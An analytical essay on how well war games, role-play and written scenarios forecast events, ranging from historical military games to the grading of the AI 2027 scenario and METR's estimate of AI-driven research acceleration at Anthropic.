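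Green disguised most of the cases so that nobody could answer by remembering the outcome. Syria, for instance, appeared as "Midistan". Disguising the cases avoids the contamination that makes backcasts with language models unreliable, but it also prevents experts from using what they know about the real parties, so a specialist on the Syrian government would have had little advantage over a student.

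The people who wrote the descriptions usually knew how the conflict had ended, and for six of the eight conflicts they also compiled the list of possible decisions afterwards. They may have included the facts that turned out to matter and left out distractions. *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016) mentions Bolton's related objection that designing a role-play already takes some knowledge of game theory. Whoever decides which parties take part has done some of the analysis before play begins. The designers of an AI game have to make the same decisions without knowing the outcome.

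The studies also need independent replication. Armstrong, a long-standing advocate of role-play, had gathered much of the earlier data with colleagues. With the editor's permission, he had also promised Green that the journal would accept the 2002 paper if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers. Armstrong disclosed this and asked for a replication by someone who expected game theory to do well. Green replied to the critics with additional evidence in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), but in 2005 he still knew of no comparison of these methods by anyone except Armstrong and himself.

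Even if the results hold up, they concern a single decision that was about to be made. A game about an AI race covers years, and every decision changes the situation for the next. If players predicted each decision correctly 62% of the time, and their errors were independent, they would get five in a row right only 9% of the time. The experiments therefore support using role-play to predict how a company would respond to a particular offer next month, but give much less support for using it to predict the result of ten successive decisions.

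### The Pacific war

Chester Nimitz commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War. In 1960 he told students at the Naval War College that officers there had fought the war with Japan in war games in so many ways that "nothing that happened during the War was a surprise". The historian Craig Symonds, quoted in Naval History and Heritage Command's *Nimitz Diary Unveils Naval War College Legacy of Learning*, adds one exception, the kamikaze attacks.

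The Hoover Institution treats the remark as part of a myth in which the college secured victory in the Pacific simply by doing its job well. There is good evidence that the college played many games about a war with Japan and that Nimitz valued them, but this doesn't show that the games predicted the war. Officers who have played a war in very many ways will have seen events similar to most of what later happens, and much that never happens, and they can't tell beforehand which is which. The games are still useful preparation, because an officer who has met a problem before may respond faster.

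By contrast, Japan's war games before the Battle of Midway in 1942 are remembered as a warning that commanders ignored. In the version told in Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Midway*, the officer playing the Americans did exactly what Nimitz later did, with similar results. The umpire ruled this impossible and reversed the Japanese losses.

The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) makes the best-known incident look less prophetic. The American player sent land-based bombers from Midway against the Japanese carriers. The umpire rolled dice and got nine hits, enough to sink the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Admiral Ugaki Matome thought this was ludicrous. In the real battle, dive bombers from American carriers sank both ships, and the bombers based on Midway hit no carriers. Ugaki therefore had reason to doubt the land-based bombers. The game happened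 to predict both losses, but for the wrong reason, much as two errors cancelled out in Mitchell's climate projection.

The stronger criticism is that the staff did not take the game seriously. Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully, who wrote a history of the battle, call it "four days of scripted silliness". An umpire may reasonably correct an implausible dice roll. But even if the planners doubted the bombers' result, they could have asked what would happen if they lost two carriers, since the plan depended on keeping its ships.

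### Vietnam

The Pentagon's SIGMA games, played between 1962 and 1967, are better evidence of foresight. According to War on the Rocks, an American national security magazine, they repeatedly pointed to a costly quagmire if the United States relied on bombing, even though the scenarios, rules and players changed. In one 1964 game, General Earle Wheeler led the team that played North Vietnam. *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, a press report kept by the CIA, quotes former official Robert Johnson as recalling that Hanoi did not give in to American pressure but sent more troops south.

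Repeated agreement between different groups is more impressive than one lucky game, but these groups were not independent. They came from the same government, and officials may already have doubted that bombing would work. The 1964 game belonged to a wider study, which also predicted growing opposition at home. The Hoover Institution's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* lists three teams of about 15 people and "free adjudication", meaning the referees ruled by judgement rather than fixed rules. The games may therefore have brought out what well-informed officials already suspected. This would still have been worth knowing, because there is little evidence that the games changed any major decision.

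The Hoover Institution also claims that the games correctly predicted the dates when American bombing would begin and marines would land at Da Nang. The players included men who helped run the war, such as the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy. If officials were already thinking about when to start bombing, a matching date would reflect their plans rather than the game's power to predict. The quagmire in the games is a more useful result because it depended on how the other side would respond.

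### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge was a three-week American military exercise in the summer of 2002. According to an Army Times report reproduced in Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008), it cost $250 million and involved 13,500 participants. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the opposing force. In the best-known episode, his side sank much of the American fleet in a surprise attack, and the organisers put the ships back into the exercise. Van Riper complained that the exercise was "almost entirely scripted" and that the organisers had rigged it to approve the new ideas about warfare it was supposed to test.

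*The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Task & Purpose) explains that the military's own review acknowledged the main complaint, that the organisers had restricted free play so that the American side would win. Van Riper's own report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge* (National Security Archive, 2002), quotes the commander in charge telling reporters beforehand that the exercise was "the key to military transformation", a claim that would have made a negative result awkward.

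Refloating the ships may have been reasonable, because thousands of people had come to train and couldn't do so with the fleet sunk. But once the organisers had decided who would win, citing the victory as evidence for their methods of fighting would be strictly circular.

The Pentagon released part of Van Riper's report only in 2024, eleven years after a researcher asked for it. The National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024) quotes the researcher's view that the report's findings foreshadowed the difficulties of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The exercise exposed a weakness, but one successful attack can't show how often such an attack would work, so the common story that a maverick general proved the Pentagon wrong goes too far.

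### Remembering the games that came true

If military staffs play 200 games about future wars, and each has a 5% chance of resembling later events by luck, about ten will seem to have predicted those events. A historian who collects famous games will find those ten and have little reason to look for the other 190.

Green's 2002 paper opens with a story of this kind. Executives of a New Zealand electricity company acted out how their competitors would behave in a new market. They ignored the result because it conflicted with their beliefs, and one of them later said that the exercise "had already foretold the future". If the competitors had behaved differently, the story would probably not have appeared in a paper on forecasting. Armstrong has also cited the Vietnam game as a success for role-play. Such stories can show that a game once gave a good warning, but they can't show how often games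 give bad warnings.

Working out a success rate would require records of all the games, including the dull ones. The US Department of Defense is far from having those records, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023) examined games that the department used for analysis between 2017 and 2021. The department stored results in systems that did not share data, and it did not circulate information about upcoming games. No single office oversaw all the games, and none of the five services had standard training or qualifications for the people who ran them.

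GAO also identified 13 principles that defence organisations commonly use to judge the quality of a game. It made ten recommendations, including better sharing of data, and the department accepted them. GAO reviewed how the department runs its games, so its findings don't show whether the games' results were right. Five years after Pentagon leaders began promoting war games again, an article in War on the Rocks said "we still don't know" whether the department's games work.

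AI game designers could avoid this problem while the field is young. They would need to publish the date and main events of every game before anyone knows which games will look prophetic.

### What a single game can establish

In *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006), Robert Rubel, who chaired the Naval War College's war gaming department, calls the knowledge from games "indicative". At best, a game can indicate what might happen and what might cause it. Rubel doesn't think a game can truly predict a war, because too many small accidents affect one, and a game's lessons depend on what its designers left out.

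This follows from the problems people use games for. If a submarine's habits are known and only its location is uncertain, a calculation is enough. Games become useful when planners don't know which factors matter. A loose method suits such a problem, but its results are loose too. Rubel recommends leaving out detail that doesn't serve the game's purpose, since too much can hide the relationship the designers want to study.

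Rubel warns about "game artifacts", faults in the game that break the link between cause and effect. If an umpire reads a result from the wrong table, every later decision that depends on it is tainted. Players learn nothing about the real confusion of war from a software error that displays an enemy unit in the wrong place, though organisers may be tempted to excuse the error as such confusion. Players can also create artifacts. A game depends on players trying to make good decisions, and some may act carelessly because nothing is at stake. Such carelessness is harder to detect than the use of a wrong table.

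Some knowledge from games is much firmer because it concerns something real that is part of the game. In one homeland security game, a state agency learned that it had to request federal help formally after a disaster rather than wait for it to arrive. That legal requirement didn't depend on the imaginary disaster. Similarly, when players work through a real chain of command, their delays and misunderstandings are actual behaviour, although a single game gives only one observation of it. An AI exercise might show reliably that two ministries each think the other is responsible for shutting down a data centre, even if the emergency that exposed the problem is far-fetched.

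Games can also raise useful questions, and GAO mentions that officials may need to resolve some of them before they adopt a policy. A question can be worth asking even if the event it describes is improbable, and people can answer it by other means. "What if Hanoi responds to bombing by sending more troops?" was a good question in 1964 whether or not the referee's ruling was realistic, and intelligence analysts could have studied it. Most objections to games as forecasts don't apply to this use. But a game can raise more questions than anyone has time to investigate, and its designers still influence which ones come up.

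Becca Wasser, who runs a gaming laboratory at an American think tank, says in Gordon's *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds* that people take different lessons from the same game. She recommends always combining games with other research. Rubel warns that games nobody checks can produce "valid-looking garbage".

### Games as experiments

If a game ends in nuclear war after one side receives a new weapon, the same players might have started the war without it. To find out whether the weapon made a difference, researchers have to run many games with it and many without it, and assign players to the two versions at random. Features that both versions share, such as an unrealistic map, then can't explain a difference in how often the games end in war, unless those features change how players react to the weapon.

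Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, compared two versions of an online game called SIGNAL. In 210 games, the nuclear powers had only high-yield nuclear weapons. In another 216, they also had nuclear weapons with more limited effects, which some strategists fear would make nuclear war easier to start. Players used nuclear weapons slightly more often in the second version, but the difference was not statistically significant, even when the researchers left out the last round, where players have little future to worry about. Nobody can separate the effect of the final turn from other influences on players in Intelligence Rising.

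The experiment doesn't rule out that the weapons make a difference. If players used nuclear weapons in about half the games, chance could easily produce a gap of up to nine or ten percentage points between the versions, so a smaller effect might go unnoticed. Both sides also had the same weapons in each version, so the result may not apply when only one side has the new kind.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used war games with 580 players to study how weaknesses in computer networks affect a nuclear crisis. One hypothesis was that leaders who fear a cyberattack on their nuclear weapons will strike first. The games suggested that this fear gives them no immediate reason to do so. Jacquelyn Schneider told The Record that she usually puts four to six people in a group, with roles such as head of state and finance minister. Because the members of a group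 decide together, each group counts as one observation, and 580 players make only about 100 to 145 groups of that size.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a similar experiment about AI. In early 2023 the think tank asked people with at least ten years' experience in national security to handle a crisis with a rival power, and varied what they knew about the rival's use of AI. The difference in what they knew had no observable effect on their strategy. A single game could easily have given the opposite impression, since players who hear about an enemy's AI will probably talk about it even if it doesn't change what they do.

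Experiments like these require short games. If one version of a game ends in war 40% of the time and another 60%, researchers need about 95 games of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With a game as long as Intelligence Rising, that would take nearly 900 hours. Researchers need fewer games when the starting rate is close to zero, as it was for teams that delayed deployment.

### The Taiwan games

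CSIS played out a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times in a war game that was too elaborate to repeat hundreds of times. *The First Battle of the Next War* reports that the invasion failed in most scenarios, but at a heavy price for the American side and its allies, whose losses included dozens of ships, hundreds of planes and tens of thousands of troops.

The designers made many of the important choices before play began. Breaking Defense (2022) explains that the games assumed China would invade and the United States would intervene, while Japan would let American forces use its bases but fight only if attacked. The games therefore can't show how likely an invasion or intervention is. Fixed rules based on history and weapons data determined the results of the fighting, so a referee could not favour one side in one game and the other in the next.

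The CSIS team played its most likely set of assumptions three times and changed assumptions in the other 21 games. *CSIS Taiwan War Game* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2025) groups the games into base, pessimistic and optimistic scenarios, one in which Taiwan fights alone, and one called "Ragnarok". Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis* points out that the base scenario assumed Chinese landing forces were as competent as American ones in 1944 and 1945, so readers who doubt this at least know which assumption to dispute.

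This method is a sensitivity analysis with human players. It can show that a result holds under many changes in assumptions, which a single game cannot, but it is less good at measuring the effect of any one change. If one game in three goes badly for Taiwan because of the players and the dice, a single game with a new assumption has a one-in-three chance of going badly even if the assumption makes no difference. Changes that work directly through the combat rules, such as fewer missiles, are easier to interpret than changes that work through the players' choices.

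The share of games that end a certain way isn't the probability of that outcome, because the designers chose the mix of assumptions. CSIS ran 26 games about a blockade of Taiwan. Its report, reposted by the Republic of Agora (2025), describes a grid that combines levels of Chinese escalation with levels of American and Taiwanese escalation. The designers left out combinations in which the forces were too unequal to be interesting. That is a sensible way to cover many possibilities, but the number of victories would depend on which combinations they included. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Nuclear War Games* (2024) reports that three of 15 American–Chinese nuclear games ended in general nuclear war. That share isn't the probability of nuclear war either, and even as an estimate of how often those players would reach that outcome, it is compatible with any rate from about 4% to 48%.

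### Who plays

Random assignment makes the groups comparable with each other, but not with the people who would handle a real crisis. Suppose that students start a war in 40% of games whether or not they have a new weapon, while officials do so in 10% of games without it and 30% with it. An experiment with students would find no effect from the weapon, however often the researchers repeated it. The same problem arises when language models play the roles of people.

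Armstrong (2001) advises in *Role Playing* that players should be somewhat similar to the people they represent. Green's results suggest that a rough resemblance may be enough for some conflicts, because students predicted what steel managers and nurses' unions would do. Casting also made little difference in the steel company's case. When Green gave the chairman's role to "natural leaders" and the financial roles to people good with numbers, five of eight groups were right, compared with five of nine under ordinary casting. But these samples are tiny, and the results may not apply to nuclear crises, which most people have less experience of than pay disputes.

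Reddie (2024) lists the difference between elite and ordinary players as a question for further research. Researchers could answer it by having officials and students play the same two versions of a game, then checking whether the difference between versions affects both groups in the same way. For AI games, the comparison should also include people who run AI companies, since they would make many of the decisions but seldom have time to play.

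## AI scenarios graded against events

Most war games leave no complete record of hits and misses. The AI Futures Project put dates and numbers into its scenario *AI 2027* and later checked them. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the pace of events with the pace in the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. In February 2026 the combined figure for the quantitative predictions was about 0.65. The project judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

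In *AI 2027*, AI takes over coding about 21 months after publication, and superintelligence follows about a year later. If progress continues at 0.65 times the scenario's pace, these events would instead come about 32 and 51 months after publication, in late 2027 and mid-2029. The writers then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and arrived at mid-2028 and mid-2030.

By August they put the pace at 70 to 90%. Kokotajlo used 75% as a working figure, which implied that coding would be fully automated in mid-2027, and he moved his own forecast a month earlier to account for it.

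Stretching the scenario's timeline assumes that it has the right events in the right order and is wrong only about their speed. The writers' method includes a check on whether events are going in a different direction, but it doesn't specify what would count. The scenario's clearest political miss was its prediction that the Chinese government would consolidate the country's AI projects in mid-2026 and give priority to acquiring computing power. In August the AI Futures Project conceded that it would probably have heard if this had happened. But at 75% of the scenario's pace, an event due in mid-2026 would arrive around the end of the year, so the 75% grade could excuse the miss. Without a deadline, critics can't show that a prediction is wrong rather than late.

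### Choosing what counts

The February grade depended on how the writers averaged. Averaging within categories first gave 58 to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 were about computing power. For example, if those seven were exactly on pace and the other eight, split equally among four categories, were at half pace, the average prediction would be at 73% and the average category at 60%. The writers preferred the lower figure because computing power is not what they are most uncertain about. To their credit, they also published the higher one.

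They graded themselves more leniently on the time horizon. It grew at 0.66 times the pace shown in their published graph, but that graph contained an error. It grew at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of their original model that matched the scenario's dates. Comparing against the model run is a better test of the model, but comparing against the graph is fairer to readers, who had seen only the graph.

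In August the writers removed old predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. They had predicted that AI would solve 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, but the best system solved 74.5%. They also dropped predictions about computing power, which had mostly been on pace, so it isn't obvious that the removals raised the grade. But the February and August figures cover different sets of predictions, so the rise between them can't be read simply as faster AI progress. If the writers had set a rule at publication for when to retire predictions, they would have avoided this problem.

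The scenario's largest error in August was on public concern, which grew much less in the chosen survey than the scenario had predicted. The writers wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed far more prominent than a year earlier. They may well be right, but forecasters seldom reconsider their choice of measure when a prediction has come true.

Outside graders have not been stricter than the writers themselves. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, and put reality about a month behind. A delay of one month in six means that progress ran at 83% of the predicted pace, so this is a weaker endorsement than it sounds. The assessment also seems too generous, because the best SWE-bench score at the end of the year was still only 81%. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's February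 post quoted an estimate of 70% from ChatGPT, but ChatGPT had reached it by adjusting the writers' own 65% upwards, so it is hardly independent.

### What a correct prediction tests

The main claim of *AI 2027* is that AI will speed up AI research, which will produce better AI, and so on until progress becomes explosive. Many of its other predictions could come true even if that doesn't happen.

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened | What it mainly tests |
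|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion | growth in demand |
| OpenAI's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | investors' expectations |
| Lead of the top American company, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months | whether one company can pull ahead |
| Chinese lag behind the best American models, mid-2026 | about 6 months | about 7 months | how fast rivals catch up |
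| Chinese government consolidates AI projects | mid-2026 | no sign by August 2026 | how governments respond |

The revenue forecast was good. OpenAI had started the year at about $5.5 billion, and many forecasters were assuming growth of two to three times, which would have given $11 to 16.5 billion. But a forecaster could have reached $18 billion by expecting slightly faster growth, without any opinion about automated research. The prediction about China was riskier because it depended on a view of how governments behave, which can't be extrapolated from a trend, and so far it has failed.

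Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 forecasters predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The survey shows how little one can conclude from a year of benchmark scores.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 41% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

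About half of the forecasters expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and the rest expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate. One reason is that people with long timelines don't necessarily expect slow progress on benchmarks. Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades, differs from Lifland mainly in thinking that benchmarks are a weaker sign of how close AI is to replacing people. If both groups expect the same scores, the scores can't show which group is right.

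### Measuring the mechanism

Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research would test the scenario's main claim directly, but for a long time nobody had a good measurement. An experiment by METR with early-2025 tools found that programmers took longer when allowed to use AI. When METR (2026) tried again, many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably biased the measured benefit downwards.

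The writers had overestimated AI's contribution at the start of 2025, which also distorted the grading. By the end of the year, they thought it had only reached the level they had originally assumed for the beginning. Suppose a scenario has AI's speed-up rise from 1.2 to 1.4 while the real figure rises from 1.0 to 1.2. Both rise by 0.2, but a grader who looks only at the level will report no progress, because the real figure ends where the scenario began. One of the writers therefore told a reader that the grade was arguably too harsh.

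Faster progress alone wouldn't settle the matter, because it could have other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures in April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought it less plausible that AI had tripled the speed of Anthropic's research than that the company's Claude Mythos was just a much larger model.

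In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined both the speed of AI progress at Anthropic and its cause. METR staff studied internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team agreed that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) quote METR as saying that Anthropic seemed to have made as much benchmark progress in one year as in the previous two.

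The public part of the case is a graph of Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

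Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone would fit a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change of pace. When the unreleased models are included, a jump alone is no longer enough. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fits quite well, which is still a real acceleration, but a smaller one.

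METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, and thought factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025. Readers can't check its guess that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that releasing it could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the redacted items. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) mentions METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the analysis behind that finding is also missing.

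METR took no payment, kept control of its conclusions, and had seen data that its critics had not, so its judgement is surely worth more than an outsider's. But the next step in the argument relies heavily on that judgement, and readers cannot see the reasons for it.

### From a speed-up to a forecast

The AI Futures Project needed AI's contribution alone. One way to isolate it is to treat the acceleration as a product of two factors, so that

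AI's factor = (total acceleration)^(AI's share)

METR's central figures give 2^0.8, or 1.74, close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues used. The result changes a good deal across METR's range of 1.3 to 3:

| Total acceleration | AI's share 50% | AI's share 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 2.41 |

*AI 2027* has AI make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because progress also comes from larger training runs, which AI doesn't speed up in the same way. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains the conversion. Let s be the part of normal progress that comes from software and c the part that comes from training compute. If software research alone has to raise total progress by a factor a, it must go faster by

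u = a + (a − 1) × c/s

Cotra estimates that doubling total progress would take a u of 2.5 to 3, which corresponds to a c/s between 0.5 and 1. With those values of c/s, the scenario's u of 1.9 makes total progress 1.45 to 1.6 times as fast. An AI factor of 1.7 in November is therefore ahead of the scenario, by five months according to Lifland and colleagues. Attributing half of the acceleration to AI gives a factor of 1.41, which would be behind the scenario.

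The August grade put AI's contribution to research far behind the scenario, and a grade less than three months later put it well ahead. METR's estimate covers the period since October 2025, so much of the acceleration had presumably happened before August. The grade changed mostly because the evidence changed, and the August grade on the scenario's central claim had been little better than a guess.

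Cotra also estimates how much the researchers' own labour has to speed up. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the factor is u squared, or roughly six to nine. Since ideas also get harder to find, Cotra suggests about ten. That fits the factor of twelve from the polls of Anthropic's staff but not the 1.3 from OpenAI's survey, so the polls and the survey can't both be a good guide to how much AI helps at Anthropic.

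Lifland and colleagues now all think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest among them, had given a 50% chance that one would arrive before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Extending the trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated puts the superhuman researcher in late 2027, while extending the trend in its staff's reports of their own speed-up puts it in mid-2028. These methods all depend on information from one company.

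Keeping only the model runs that matched METR's estimate treats that estimate almost as an observation, although the model had put the probability of such a speed-up below 4%. Suppose instead that a speed-up factor of at least 1.7 would make METR's findings five times as likely as a lower factor would. The odds of a factor that high would then rise from 1:24 to 5:24, a probability of about 17%. To pass 50%, the findings would have to be more than 24 times as likely. The revision therefore requires either great confidence in METR's estimate or the belief that the model's probability was too low. Lifland and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, but their search for faults in the model led to no strong conclusions about what was wrong.

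### Why a detailed story seems likely

Another danger is that scenarios can lead experts to overestimate probabilities. In experiments the psychologist Philip Tetlock described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), experts considered possible futures for Canada and Japan. Working through detailed scenarios raised the probabilities they gave to the events described, until their totals for mutually exclusive outcomes exceeded 100%. Experts who were open to many points of view were more prone to this, though they were generally the better forecasters.

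Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that AI will automate its own research by 2030. They then read three stories, in which an American company, an American government project or a Chinese one does this first. They find each story believable and give it a 15% chance. Their total is now 45%, although they have learned nothing about AI. If they still give an 80% chance to no automation by 2030, their probabilities add up to 125%.

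*AI 2027* tells a single story in great detail, and each detail makes the story less likely to be exactly right. Lifland, one of its writers, had an overall forecast of 2030 when it was published, so a reader convinced by the scenario that 2027 was the likely date would have been more confident in that date than he was.

The writers reply that vagueness is worse. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland complains that people often say an AI takeover could happen but don't work out what it would look like. The same case for "concrete, falsifiable predictions" appears in the February grading. The missed prediction about China supports it, because nobody could have caught that error in a scenario that said only that governments would take AI more seriously.

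Grading scenarios against events is a good answer to the charge that they are untestable, but it doesn't answer Tetlock's objection, because readers form their opinions long before anyone can grade the predictions. Writers could protect readers by listing the main alternatives beside the story, with probabilities that add up to 100%. It would also be simple to ask readers for such a list before and after they read the scenario.

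### Observations that would separate the views

Three views now compete, and they differ on several measurable points. The first is the scenario's research loop. The second is that progress will continue at its recent pace, whatever the cause. The third is that AI will spread slowly into work that is hard to specify and check, even if benchmark scores rise quickly.

| Observation | Research loop | Plain trend | Slow diffusion |
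|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress if training compute grows as before | keeps rising | stays constant | no clear prediction |
| Research teams that lose access to the newest AI | fall far behind | no clear prediction | slow down only a little |
| Developers with weaker internal AI | accelerate less | continue their own trends | no clear prediction |
| Open-ended work | improves soon after benchmarks | follows its own past trend | lags by years |

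The first observation takes patience. Anthropic's index has recently been rising by about 29 points a year, compared with about 15 before. If the pace doubles again over the next year, the gains will be:

| Points gained after | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the old pace | 4 | 8 | 15 |
| Constant at the new pace | 7 | 15 | 29 |
| Pace doubles over the year | 8 | 17 | 42 |

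On METR's graph, models plotted at the same date differ by more than a point and a half. After three months nobody could tell a constant pace from an accelerating one, but after a year the difference should be clear, unless the benchmarks have become too easy to measure it. A scenario that included these numbers in advance could be tested much more strictly than one that predicted only "fast progress".

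METR's figure for all developers is 1.4, against 1.9 for Anthropic. The research loop would produce this gap if Anthropic has the most useful internal AI, but METR offers two more mundane explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025, which surprised even forecasters who expected rapid progress and is already some evidence against slow diffusion.

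The best test of the loop would be to withdraw the newest AI from randomly chosen research teams, because the groups would not otherwise differ systematically. This would slow down a company in a race, and a few weeks might be too short for the effect on finished models to appear. METR's volunteers could refuse to work without AI, but a company can assign its own staff, and it could start with teams whose results it already measures.
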